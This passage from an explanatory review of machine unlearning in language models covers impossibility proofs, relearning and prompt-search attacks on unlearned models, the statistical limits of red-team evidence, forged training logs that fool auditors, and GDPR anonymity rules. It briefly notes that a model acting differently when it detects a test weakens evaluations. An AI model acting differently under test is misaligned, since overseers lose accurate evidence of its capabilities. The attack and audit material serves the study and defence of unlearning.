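
This is an average, so the strictness of the worst-case standard would not explain a failure to meet it. The methods studied are local, meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local in their basic forms.

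The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models train on data sets A and B in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving far from the previous weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the forget set. Each step multiplies part of the gap between the two models, so their predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can be within ε of a given control.

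Two models that learned the same example at different times can need different numbers of gradient ascent steps to forget it, so no fixed number suits both. Consider models with a single weight that are trained to predict 1 for the forgotten example, where a control that never saw the example predicts 0. One model learned the example last and predicts 0.9. Another learned it earlier, partly overwrote it, and predicts 0.8. If each step increases the error by 20%, the first model reaches the control's prediction after about 13 steps and the second after about 9. Stopping both at 9 leaves the first at 0.48, and stopping both at 13 pushes the second to −1.14.

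The exponential gap matters less than it appears to, because gradient ascent on this loss has no natural stopping point. In the example, both models eventually move far past the control, whatever order they learned in. The early steps matter more, and for those Yu and colleagues rely on experiments with language models.

They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's facts, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and each model had four versions, in which the refusals came first, second, third or fourth. The other three stages kept the same order, so all four versions of a model share one control. The table shows how far the log-probability of the refusals fell after one pass of unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A larger number means more forgetting.

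| Place of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after learning. The damage to other abilities also depended on the order. For some models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions.

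In a separate test, the researchers taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of each unsafe reply and then unlearned one of them. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of six training orders, while both did in the other two. Measuring only the unlearned phrasing would have missed this difference.

These results concern the influence of data rather than knowledge, since the target is a model trained without the forget set. They are good evidence that no single recipe will make every language model match its control. Their scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set (such as gradient difference and RMU), methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods. Princeton Language and Intelligence's web summary, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*,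 describes local algorithms as "doomed to fail" if nobody knows the order of the training stages. This is too strong for language models, because the proof covers only linear regression and the experiments cover only three algorithms.

Retrain equivalence is also a stricter requirement than being no easier to attack than the control. An unlearned model that is worse at mathematics than its control is not equivalent to it, but may still reveal nothing about the forget set.

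### Unlearning from the forget set alone

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) gives a proof that covers a wider range of algorithms, namely any method, local or not, that receives only the trained model and the forget set.

The argument begins with a learner that looks at labelled points on a line and returns the smallest positive one. Suppose one data set has positive points at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both produce the model "3". If someone asks to delete the point at 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 90 in the second. The unlearning method receives only the model and the request, which are the same in both cases, so it must respond in the same way, and no response is close to both 5 and 90.

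The formal result uses a measure of the difference between two distributions, the Rényi divergence, which must not exceed ε between the unlearned model and the control. Pure indistinguishability would be too easy, because a method that always returns the same useless model would satisfy it. Radić and colleagues therefore also require that a model with nothing to forget come back almost unchanged. (The control goes through this empty request too.) Let u be the chance that it moves by more than nearly half the distance between the two correct answers, here 5 and 90. At a standard setting of the divergence (α = 2), the two data sets imply

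ε ≥ ln 2 + 2 ln(1 − u) and ε ≥ −ln u − 2 ln 2

An ε of 0.1 therefore requires a u of at least 0.26, and an ε of 1 requires a u of at least 0.09. A method can't have both a small ε and a small u. This conflict gets worse with more data sets that look alike before the deletion and differ after it.

A model could meet the worst-case standard by memorising more. If it stored the entire data set, the unlearning method could read off the remaining data and retrain. Radić and colleagues calculate how much storage is necessary. In their construction, if the learner sees 1,000 points drawn from about a million possible positions, its output holds about 10 bits of information about the data. To serve every request to delete up to 100 points almost exactly, the model must hold about 1,000 bits. A model that can forget on request may therefore have to store more information about its training data than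 an ordinary one, which is a drawback if the purpose is privacy.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose two training sets both contain the author's biography and an interview, but the interview names her birth city only in the first set. A model trained on either set can name the city. A control trained without the biography can still name it in the first case but not in the second. Someone who has only the model and the biography can't match the right control unless they can tell from the weights whether the interview named the city.

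This difficulty applies when the aim is to remove the influence of particular training data. If the aim is to remove the birth city itself, the right result is the same in both cases, because the model should not name the city. The proof also places conditions on the learner, and nobody has shown that language models trained in the usual way meet them. Language models memorise a lot, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could make use of that. They do not claim that forget-only unlearning is always impossible. A developer who still has the training data also avoids the problem, but someone who has only downloaded an open model may not.

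### A claim about computing time

*The Fundamental Limits of LLM Unlearning* (Srivastava, 2025), a workshop paper, makes a broader claim. It defines unlearning as bringing the distribution of unlearned models close to that of retrained ones, so it too concerns data influence. According to its abstract, exact unlearning is coNP-hard for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A fast algorithm for a coNP-hard problem would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast algorithm. The abstract also claims that approximate unlearning takes at least about T^(1−o(1)) time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic puzzles require exponential time.

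Retraining without the forget set is exact unlearning under this definition and takes no longer than training. Unlearning in this sense therefore can't be coNP-hard unless every problem in coNP is easy. The hardness in the first claim must apply to some other version of the task, such as unlearning without the remaining data or deciding whether a given model has forgotten, but the abstract doesn't specify which.

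It also doesn't define T. If T is the time that retraining takes, the second claim means that no approximate method saves much. This can't hold at every ε, because at a large enough ε, returning the original model unchanged is valid and takes no time. Hardness results of this kind also concern the most difficult instances, which may look nothing like a real model and deletion request. Until other researchers have checked the proofs and the exact problem statement, the paper is weak evidence about language models in practice.

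### Why relearning succeeds

None of these results explains why a few steps of fine-tuning bring so much back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates a model's behavior from what its weights contain. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the forget set, and a control model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities until the two models' outputs almost matched. They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the control in the same way.

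When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the copy that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the control. The same happened with arithmetic, where the forget set was multiplication and division. Both copies would look like the control to someone who can only type ordinary prompts, but they are very different to someone who has the weights. Even when an unlearning method produces the outputs it aims for, this does not by itself protect against fine-tuning.

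In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of what remains in the weights after unlearning. They found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's internal states on the forget set. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were much more likely to last.

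Their approximate theory gives the share of a change that an attacker reverses in T steps as

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance, and needs 100 times as many steps to reach 90%. A plausible reading is that dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, so almost any related example pushes them back.

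Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall on the minor ones. They tested this with Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes the model on some of the facts and tests it on the rest. The table compares RMU with their best combination, which pairs this technique with an earlier one that filters dominant directions out of each training update. It shows accuracy in percent, and chance is 25%.

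| Forget set | Original model | RMU | RMU, after attack | Best combination | Best combination, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The best combination kept general knowledge, measured by MMLU, within 1.5 points of the original model's 65.1, while RMU lost between 8 and 20 points. This is much better than the results Deeb and Roger reported in 2024. Accuracy after the attack is similar to the 31.2% that their attack reached on a model that had never seen the facts, though that figure comes from different data.

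The explanation is probably incomplete. Removing the dominant directions from RMU's loss, without the earlier technique, lowered accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9% on the cybersecurity questions. In the best combination, removing the dominant directions gave an accuracy of 31.6%, against 37.6% for removing the same number of random ones, which suggests that the choice of direction matters. The theory also treats the network as approximately linear. Later attacks broke some image defences, which is a reason to wait for other teams to attack this one.

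Some models resist relearning only because unlearning has damaged them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning attacks on 11 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through unlearning on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on a modest attack budget. Some versions that regained little had already collapsed in their general behaviour.

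Fine-tuning on the whole forget set is another common test, but its results mean little without a control. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, reports that one pass over the forget set harms the unlearning from both its own method and PDU. That alone does not show that the knowledge was still there. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model as the control. Models unlearned with its method relearned TOFU's facts more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the retrained model.

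### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues turned their observation into a method. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then train a new model with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs on unlabelled text. This copying is called distillation, and AI developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model learns to behave like the unlearned one, but it cannot pick up knowledge that never affects the outputs.

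In the birth-city example, distilling model A would probably fix its response to the bad wording, because the copy would see A's answer to that wording only if it appeared in the text. Distilling B would not help, because the copy would learn to name the city 2% of the time, as B does. The arithmetic results fit this pattern. The unlearning method that removed multiplication and division most completely left 1.3% accuracy on them, while RMU left 6.8%, and the model distilled from RMU was less robust.

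Training a fresh model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also start from partly damaged weights:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned one. With a larger α, the repair took more computation and the model was more resistant to relearning. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model trained only on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

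This is the best evidence that a method needing less compute than retraining can resist an attacker who has the weights as well as a control does. But the compute saving is modest, the models were small, and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and α = 0.25, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

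Filtering the data before training remains the reference point. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training text token by token instead of dropping whole documents. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a reduction of about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, and the filtered models were ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Filtering targets knowledge rather than particular records, and because it has to happen before training, it can't satisfy a later deletion request.

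### What is impossible and what is unsolved

No useful model can avoid outputting a fact under every possible prompt, because some prompts contain the fact. Radić and colleagues proved that, for some simple learners, no method can handle every data set and every request using the forget set alone unless the model stores extra information. The theorem on deterministic unlearning shows that a repeatable procedure cannot perfectly imitate retraining. The last two results concern the influence of data, and a developer can avoid these limits by keeping the training data or adding randomness.

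Nobody has proved that removing knowledge from a language model must take nearly as much computation as retraining it, or shown at full scale that it can take much less. The methods tested so far have failed to meet the worst-case standard, though the more recent ones come closer than those of 2024. There is no known obstacle in principle to removing facts that the retained knowledge does not predict, such as a phone number. For a subject like virology, the standard is hard to define even before any attack is run, because nobody can say exactly what knowledge the control should retain.

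O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models, so a team could test this directly. They could unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model, run the same 10,000-step attack on the unlearned and filtered models, and compare the two curves.

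## The argument that a worst-case claim cannot be tested

The objection is that nobody could use the worst-case standard, because no amount of testing could show that a model had met it. Even if a developer built such a model, an auditor could run only a limited number of attacks, and she could not rule out that one she never tried would work.

### Resistance and retention

The objection conflates two claims that evidence affects in opposite ways. The resistance claim is that no attacker in a stated class can recover a fact, such as the author's birth city, and the retention claim is that the model's weights still hold that fact.

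| Claim | One successful attack | Many failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Refutes it | Support it but never prove it |
| Retention | Proves it, if the same attack fails on the control | Weaken it but never refute it |

A resistance claim, like "all swans are white", can be refuted by one counterexample but not proved by any number of confirming cases. Most general claims in science are like this, and Karl Popper thought a theory had to be refutable to count as scientific. The retention claim, by contrast, fails Popper's test, because even 1,000 failed attacks can't rule out that another would work.

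Computer security has the same asymmetry. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe a break-in, but no observation can show that a system is secure. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it, because the claim has no time limit. He adds that the list of precautions only grows, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify dropping one.

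### When nobody fixes the class

A test cannot settle a worst-case claim if the class of attackers is unspecified, because neither side has said in advance what result would change its mind. Suppose the developer of model B says that B has forgotten the author's birth city. A tester fine-tunes B on the birth cities of other authors, and B then names the right city nearly every time. The developer can reply that the fine-tuning taught B the answer, or that no real user would do this. If the attack had failed, the tester could have said that a better attacker would succeed.

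The tester's reply would apply equally to C, the control, which was never trained on text about the city, so the reply can't be evidence that B remembers anything.

Herley considers replacing "secure" with a list of goals. An observer can check whether a system meets the goals, but the claim that meeting them is enough to prevent harm is separate, and it fails when an attacker "steps outside" the list. For unlearning, an auditor can test the claim that nobody limited to 3,000 prompts can single out the city. Tests on the model cannot show whether anyone will ever send more than 3,000 prompts, because that depends on what people do.

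### What a clean result bounds

Suppose that each test leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no leaks can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 0.05. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%.

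Random testing bounds the mean leak over the distribution that the tests came from, but it reveals little about the maximum. If an auditor draws 300 of A's wordings at random, the chance that she never draws the bad one is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If she samples one answer to each, A passes without any leak 56% of the time and the control does so 55% of the time, so she can't tell them apart with this test. She would find a leak in B more than 99% of the time.

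She would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing A's bad wording. In this example she would do better to go through all 1,000 wordings once, but nobody can list every prompt that a real model might receive. After 300 clean tests, she can say that wordings that leak almost every time make up less than about 1% of the distribution. That is useful, but it still allows up to 100 leaks per 10,000 questions.

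### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, works out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at an elevated rate p, or at a lower, acceptable rate r × p. If n independent tests find no harm, the odds on the elevated rate get multiplied by

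Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]ⁿ

Suppose r = 0.5 and n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 1%, Λ is 0.07, and a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk about 14-fold. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and a clean result lowers a 50% probability of elevated risk only to 44%.

An evaluation's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can shift these odds within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings, and rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise either one.

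A certain harm rate marks the limit of what clean tests can certify. If N is the largest affordable number of independent tests, and the evaluator wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, the limit is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 tests and r = 0.5, p_min is about one in 72,000 if a clean result only has to halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For rarer harms, 100,000 clean tests are not enough. The stakes determine τ. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start out even, a clean result has to cut them 100-fold. That takes 915 tests for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

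The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and the limit of 100,000 tests is a guess about costs. Rybak and colleagues allowed their automated search up to 4,220 prompts on each of 400 TOFU questions, or about 1.7 million in all, though those prompts were far from independent. Questions in ordinary test sets may not be independent either. If 300 questions come in groups of ten paraphrases, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 provide about as much information as 158 independent questions.

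One of Kaur's headline findings is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 tests, this happens when the elevated rate is above 0.13%. But above 0.27%, one failure in 520 also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts more failures. The two observations support opposite hypotheses, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison matters little to a worst-case claim because, as Kaur notes, a reproduced failure shows what a model can do, which a clean result can't settle however many tests it covers.

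### Adaptive testing and what counts as one test

The same reasoning applies to attackers who adapt as they go. Let q₁ be the probability that a whole attack succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the model is safe. One failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Asking 300 random questions once each and finding no leak changes the odds that the model is like A rather than C by less than 2%. The 3,000-query search described earlier, which asks every wording three times, exposes A with probability 0.86 and raises a false alarm on C with probability about 0.004. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is like A fall about sevenfold, and a second clean search brings the total drop to almost 50-fold. The extra evidence comes from repeating each wording, which separates A from C far better than asking more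 questions once.

The strength of the evidence from a failed attack also depends on how often the attack succeeds against safe models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and a single failure is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. Published attack success rates usually give only the equivalent of q₁, the success rate against unsafe models.

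An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one test. A second test means starting again with a different person or random seed. Kaur calls this kind of miscounting the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the method. Even published figures can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per answer, which is the rate a user faces.

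An evaluator also has to measure q₁ on a model known to have the capability. If the tested model behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured q₁ will be too high, and a failed attack will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Attacks that supply the answer

Failed attacks do not prove that a model has forgotten something, and successful attacks may not prove that it had retained the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined whether attacks recover knowledge or add it.

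Łucki and colleagues searched for a text to place before WMDP's biosecurity questions. Stating the answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. A text of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry at most about 1,500 bits, so it has room for the answers. But they tuned the text on six questions, so it could have picked up the other answers only through the original model, whose internal states guided the search.

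Feng and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP test questions until it had memorised them. They used that model and seven of the questions to search for a helpful text, then put the text in front of the questions for the ordinary model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that the text injects knowledge. The text could instead have helped the model use biology it already knew, since a general-purpose model isn't a control that lacks knowledge of biology. Either way, the ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so a rise of 14 points under attack can't by itself show that unlearning failed.

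Their test of fine-tuning has a better control. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU existed, so it can't know anything about TOFU's invented authors. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though they concern different people. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, which presumably share patterns that a model can learn from a sample. Part of any recovery on TOFU after relearning could therefore come from those patterns.

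The format of the test also changes the result. With the text found by the search, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when the evaluators took its most probable answer letter (A, B, C or D), but 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote out. After fine-tuning, models regained their original accuracy when it was measured by letters, but not when it was measured by the probability of the answer's wording. This difference was largest for NPO. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data, so an attacker who knows how the developer did the unlearning has an advantage.

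A further test used a search for the shortest prompt that would produce the right answer, and counted a success when that prompt was short enough. RMU and NPO both slightly reduced the success rate when answers were judged by letters. When written answers were judged, RMU reduced the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above its level before unlearning.

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will later use the model. In practice, they want attackers to have a declared limit on added information and researchers to report leakage in several formats side by side.

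The first principle is hard to dispute, though nobody has a good measure of how much information an attack adds. The second fits an average-case standard better than a worst-case one. If an attack extracts a fact in any format and the control doesn't produce it under the same attack, the unlearned model has kept that fact. A disagreement between formats is inconclusive only when the evaluator can't rule out that the attack succeeded by pushing the model towards an answer letter.

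### What weights can't prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* why an auditor cannot rely on inspecting the weights or training records instead of attacking the model if its owner may be dishonest.

Models usually learn in small steps, each of which changes the weights by the average of the changes computed for a batch of examples. Different batches can produce the same average change, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. Training with or without a particular record can therefore produce the same weights. If forgetting a record means having weights that training without it *could* have produced, a model's owner might meet the definition by doing nothing.

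Training logs don't solve the problem because an owner can forge them. A log lists the weights at each stage and the batch used between stages, so an inspector can rerun any step to check whether the batch leads from one set of weights to the next. To hide a record, the owner can leave the logged weights unchanged and replace each batch that contained the record with one that has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues prove that, when two data sets come from the same source, the probability that one can replace the other within any fixed error approaches 1 as batches grow.

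They tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replaced steps produced weights within about a millionth of the recorded ones. When the replacements came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. They present these as initial results, and a stricter inspection might catch the substitution. The work doesn't show the same for a large language model.

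They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure. A model owner can at most prove to an outsider that they ran a particular algorithm, perhaps with the kind of cryptographic proof that Eisenhofer and colleagues developed.

That conclusion is right about proving that data was *not* used, but it goes too far if it suggests that weights are no evidence at all. Some carefully chosen sequence of other texts could, in principle, produce a model that recites an author's random ten-digit phone number, but honest random training would almost never do so. Certified removal avoids the difficulty by comparing how probable the weights are with and without the record, whereas the argument by Thudi and colleagues concerns only whether the weights are possible. They accept that certificates give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone must still check that the owner ran the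 certified algorithm.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests whether an auditor with both the original and the unlearned model can tell forget-set texts from retain-set texts by how much the model's treatment of them changed. None of 11 existing methods did well on this test, forgetting, retained ability and privacy all at once. The paper's own method deliberately widens the difference for auditors and hides it from ordinary users. An audit can then show that the developer did something to the user's data, but it is weak evidence that none of the data remains in the model, because the developer adds the signal on purpose.

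### Making a failed attack count

The replies to the untestability objection are mostly about how an evaluator sets up the test.

The developer should state beforehand which attacks count, how many prompts or fine-tuning steps each may use, and what result would amount to failure. This prevents most arguments afterwards. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a company can publish only the checks it passed. Publishing the criteria first makes that harder. The class of attacks can be everything an attacker could do with the stated access and budget, with the auditor free to invent attacks within it. It shouldn't be a published list of prompts, because developers can train against a list.

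Running the same attack on the control separates knowledge that the attack recovered from knowledge that it added. In image generation, *UNO* (2025) took an unlearned model and a model trained only on retained images, trained each on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, and compared how often each then produced the forgotten kind of image. For hazardous biology in language models, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released can serve as approximate controls.

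A control also weakens Herley's ratchet. If an attack does equally well on a model that never had the information, the evaluator can drop it from the list of attacks that unlearning must withstand.

Without a control, the choice of fine-tuning data gives partial evidence about whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge or taught it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned by relatives of RMU fully regained forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set or related to it, while unrelated samples did not restore it. That pattern fits both explanations. Attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which is stronger evidence of recovery because biology texts are unlikely to have taught it.

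Researchers can plant facts in a model to measure how many an attack misses. Suppose the attack recovers 45 of 50 planted facts, a detection rate of about 90% with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If it then recovers none of 50 facts from the unlearned model, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the share it could recover. Allowing for the facts it misses raises the limit on the share that remains to roughly 8%. This assumes that leftover facts are as easy to find as planted ones. Unlearning may hide facts without removing them, so the planted facts should be hidden too, as when Deeb and Roger left birthdays in half of a model's layers and checked that their attack could recover them.

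Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that a check can miss a secret that a model produces only in response to an unusual prompt. They planted two secrets in each of two language models with about 1.5 billion parameters, then ran gradient difference or NPO until a standard checking program reported both secrets forgotten. The models produced one secret 83% to 92% of the time before unlearning and 2% to 12% afterwards. They produced the other only in response to a particular prompt that the program never tried. After unlearning, that prompt still produced the secret every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The researchers controlled the training and chose the prompt, so this doesn't show that ordinary models retain facts in this way. But these models are real examples of model A, because they passed the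 check and still produced a secret in response to one prompt.

Planted facts must also be hard to guess. In another of their tests, guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the more predictable secrets and none of 39 less predictable ones. The dividing line was about a one in 545 chance of guessing the secret (9.1 bits), and it depends on the privacy guarantee they were checking. By that standard, a birth city drawn evenly from 500 would be slightly too easy to guess.

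Reporting how much a given effort recovered, as in the recovery curve described earlier, is more informative than reporting that nobody recovered the knowledge. In the relearning test from *Unlearning That Lasts*, 15% was recovered after 1,000 steps. That is 9 answers out of 60, which is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere between about 7% and 27%. Another team can check that figure or try to recover more. The same experiments retrained an NPO model strengthened with SAM, the flattening method described earlier, on facts unrelated to the five events, and it recovered 58%.

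Low recovery can have causes other than forgetting, such as the model damage mentioned earlier. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also found low recovery in models that unlearning had hardly changed, because they had lost little. An evaluator can spot both cases by also reporting the model's general ability and its accuracy before the attack.

Researchers can also estimate what remains without attacking the model. Goel and colleagues compare a model's internal states before and after unlearning and count as residual knowledge any information about the forget set that both share. This method requires choosing an estimator instead of an attack, and the estimate can also miss information.

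### The choice inside an average-case claim

The error bars on an average-case result hold only for the distribution that the evaluator sampled from, so the average-case standard does not fully escape these problems. Kaur argues that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the prompts in deployment, because harmful prompts could be almost absent from the test and common in use.

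Kaur also compared two well-known lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public record of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The record covers mostly ordinary use, so the lists might still resemble what attackers send. No large public collection of attackers' prompts exists to compare them with.

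A developer who may choose the query distribution after seeing the results can therefore dodge an average-case test as easily as one who may redefine the attacker can dodge a worst-case test. In the birth-city example, the verdict on A depends on the share of people who use the bad wording, so the developer can dismiss a failure by saying "people don't ask it that way", just as they could dismiss a successful attack by saying "no real attacker would do that". But a company that keeps logs can eventually find out how people ask and correct the average. It can also see which attacks people have tried, but not which ones somebody will try next.

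## Choosing a standard for privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

Both standards measure how much a model leaks, but they give weight to different queries. Let w(q) be the weight on query q, with all the weights adding up to one. Then

weighted leak = Σ w(q) × ℓ(M, q)

The weighted sum of leakage over queries is the average-case mean when each weight w(q) is the fraction of users' questions that are q. Putting all the weight on the query that leaks most gives the maximum. No other weights give a larger sum, so the worst case is the mean for users who ask only that query.

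To choose between models, a developer also has to count people and harm:

expected harm = Σ (people in a group × chance that one of them gets the fact × harm if they do)

with the sum running over groups of people. Over a million ordinary queries, model A names the author's birth city about 1,950 times, B 20,000 times and the control, C, 2,000 times. Now add one determined person who has found A's rare wording, perhaps on a forum, and asks once. She gets the city from A 95% of the time, from B 2% of the time and from C 0.2% of the time. If an ordinary leak does one unit of harm and hers does K units, the totals are

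A: 1,950 + 0.95K

B: 20,000 + 0.02K

These are equal when K is about 19,400. Below that A does less harm, and above it B does. With 100 such people, the threshold falls to about 194. Disclosing one person's birth city seems unlikely to be thousands of times as bad as disclosing another's, but disclosing the address of someone hiding from a violent ex-partner could easily be that much worse than disclosing a typical address.

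The ranking also depends on how many prompts she can send. The 3,000-query search described earlier exposes A 86% of the time, while about 1,000 answers almost always expose B. If she can send that many prompts, B does more harm than A whatever the value of K.

### Personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, for example when the company processed the data unlawfully. If the company has already trained a model on the data, regulators have to decide whether the model still contains it. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB wrote the opinion for these authorities to apply case by case.

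Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not. This must hold for *any* person whose data went into the training, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. Regulators should consider the cost and time an attempt would take, the other information available to the person making it, and the technology available at the time. They should also consider whether the model could be disclosed by accident.

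This is a worst-case standard with a limited class of attackers. It protects each person separately, so a model that shields 999 people and exposes one fails. It excludes attacks that nobody would realistically attempt, so the objection that no useful model could pass doesn't apply. Accidental leaks also count, so B's 20,000 would count against B. The standard describes its tolerance only as "insignificant" and doesn't give a number.

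The test does not involve a control model. The EDPB also notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model infers it statistically. A wrong guess about a real person's birth city might therefore concern a regulator, even if a control model would have guessed just as badly.

The EDPB wants assessments of a model's anonymity to consider direct access to the model, and expects regulators to ask for different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. It notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make leaks through queries less likely without affecting direct extraction. An output filter alone is therefore unlikely to make a published model anonymous.

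An output filter can also help a company that does not claim its model is anonymous. Many companies justify their processing by a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB lists measures that can count in the company's favour, including output filters, a way for people to report memorised data so that the company can try unlearning, and later techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" the data. Suppression can therefore help make the processing lawful, but the model falls outside data protection law only if it resists extraction. If the training itself was unlawful, a regulator may order the company to erase part of the data set or, where that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole data set or the model.

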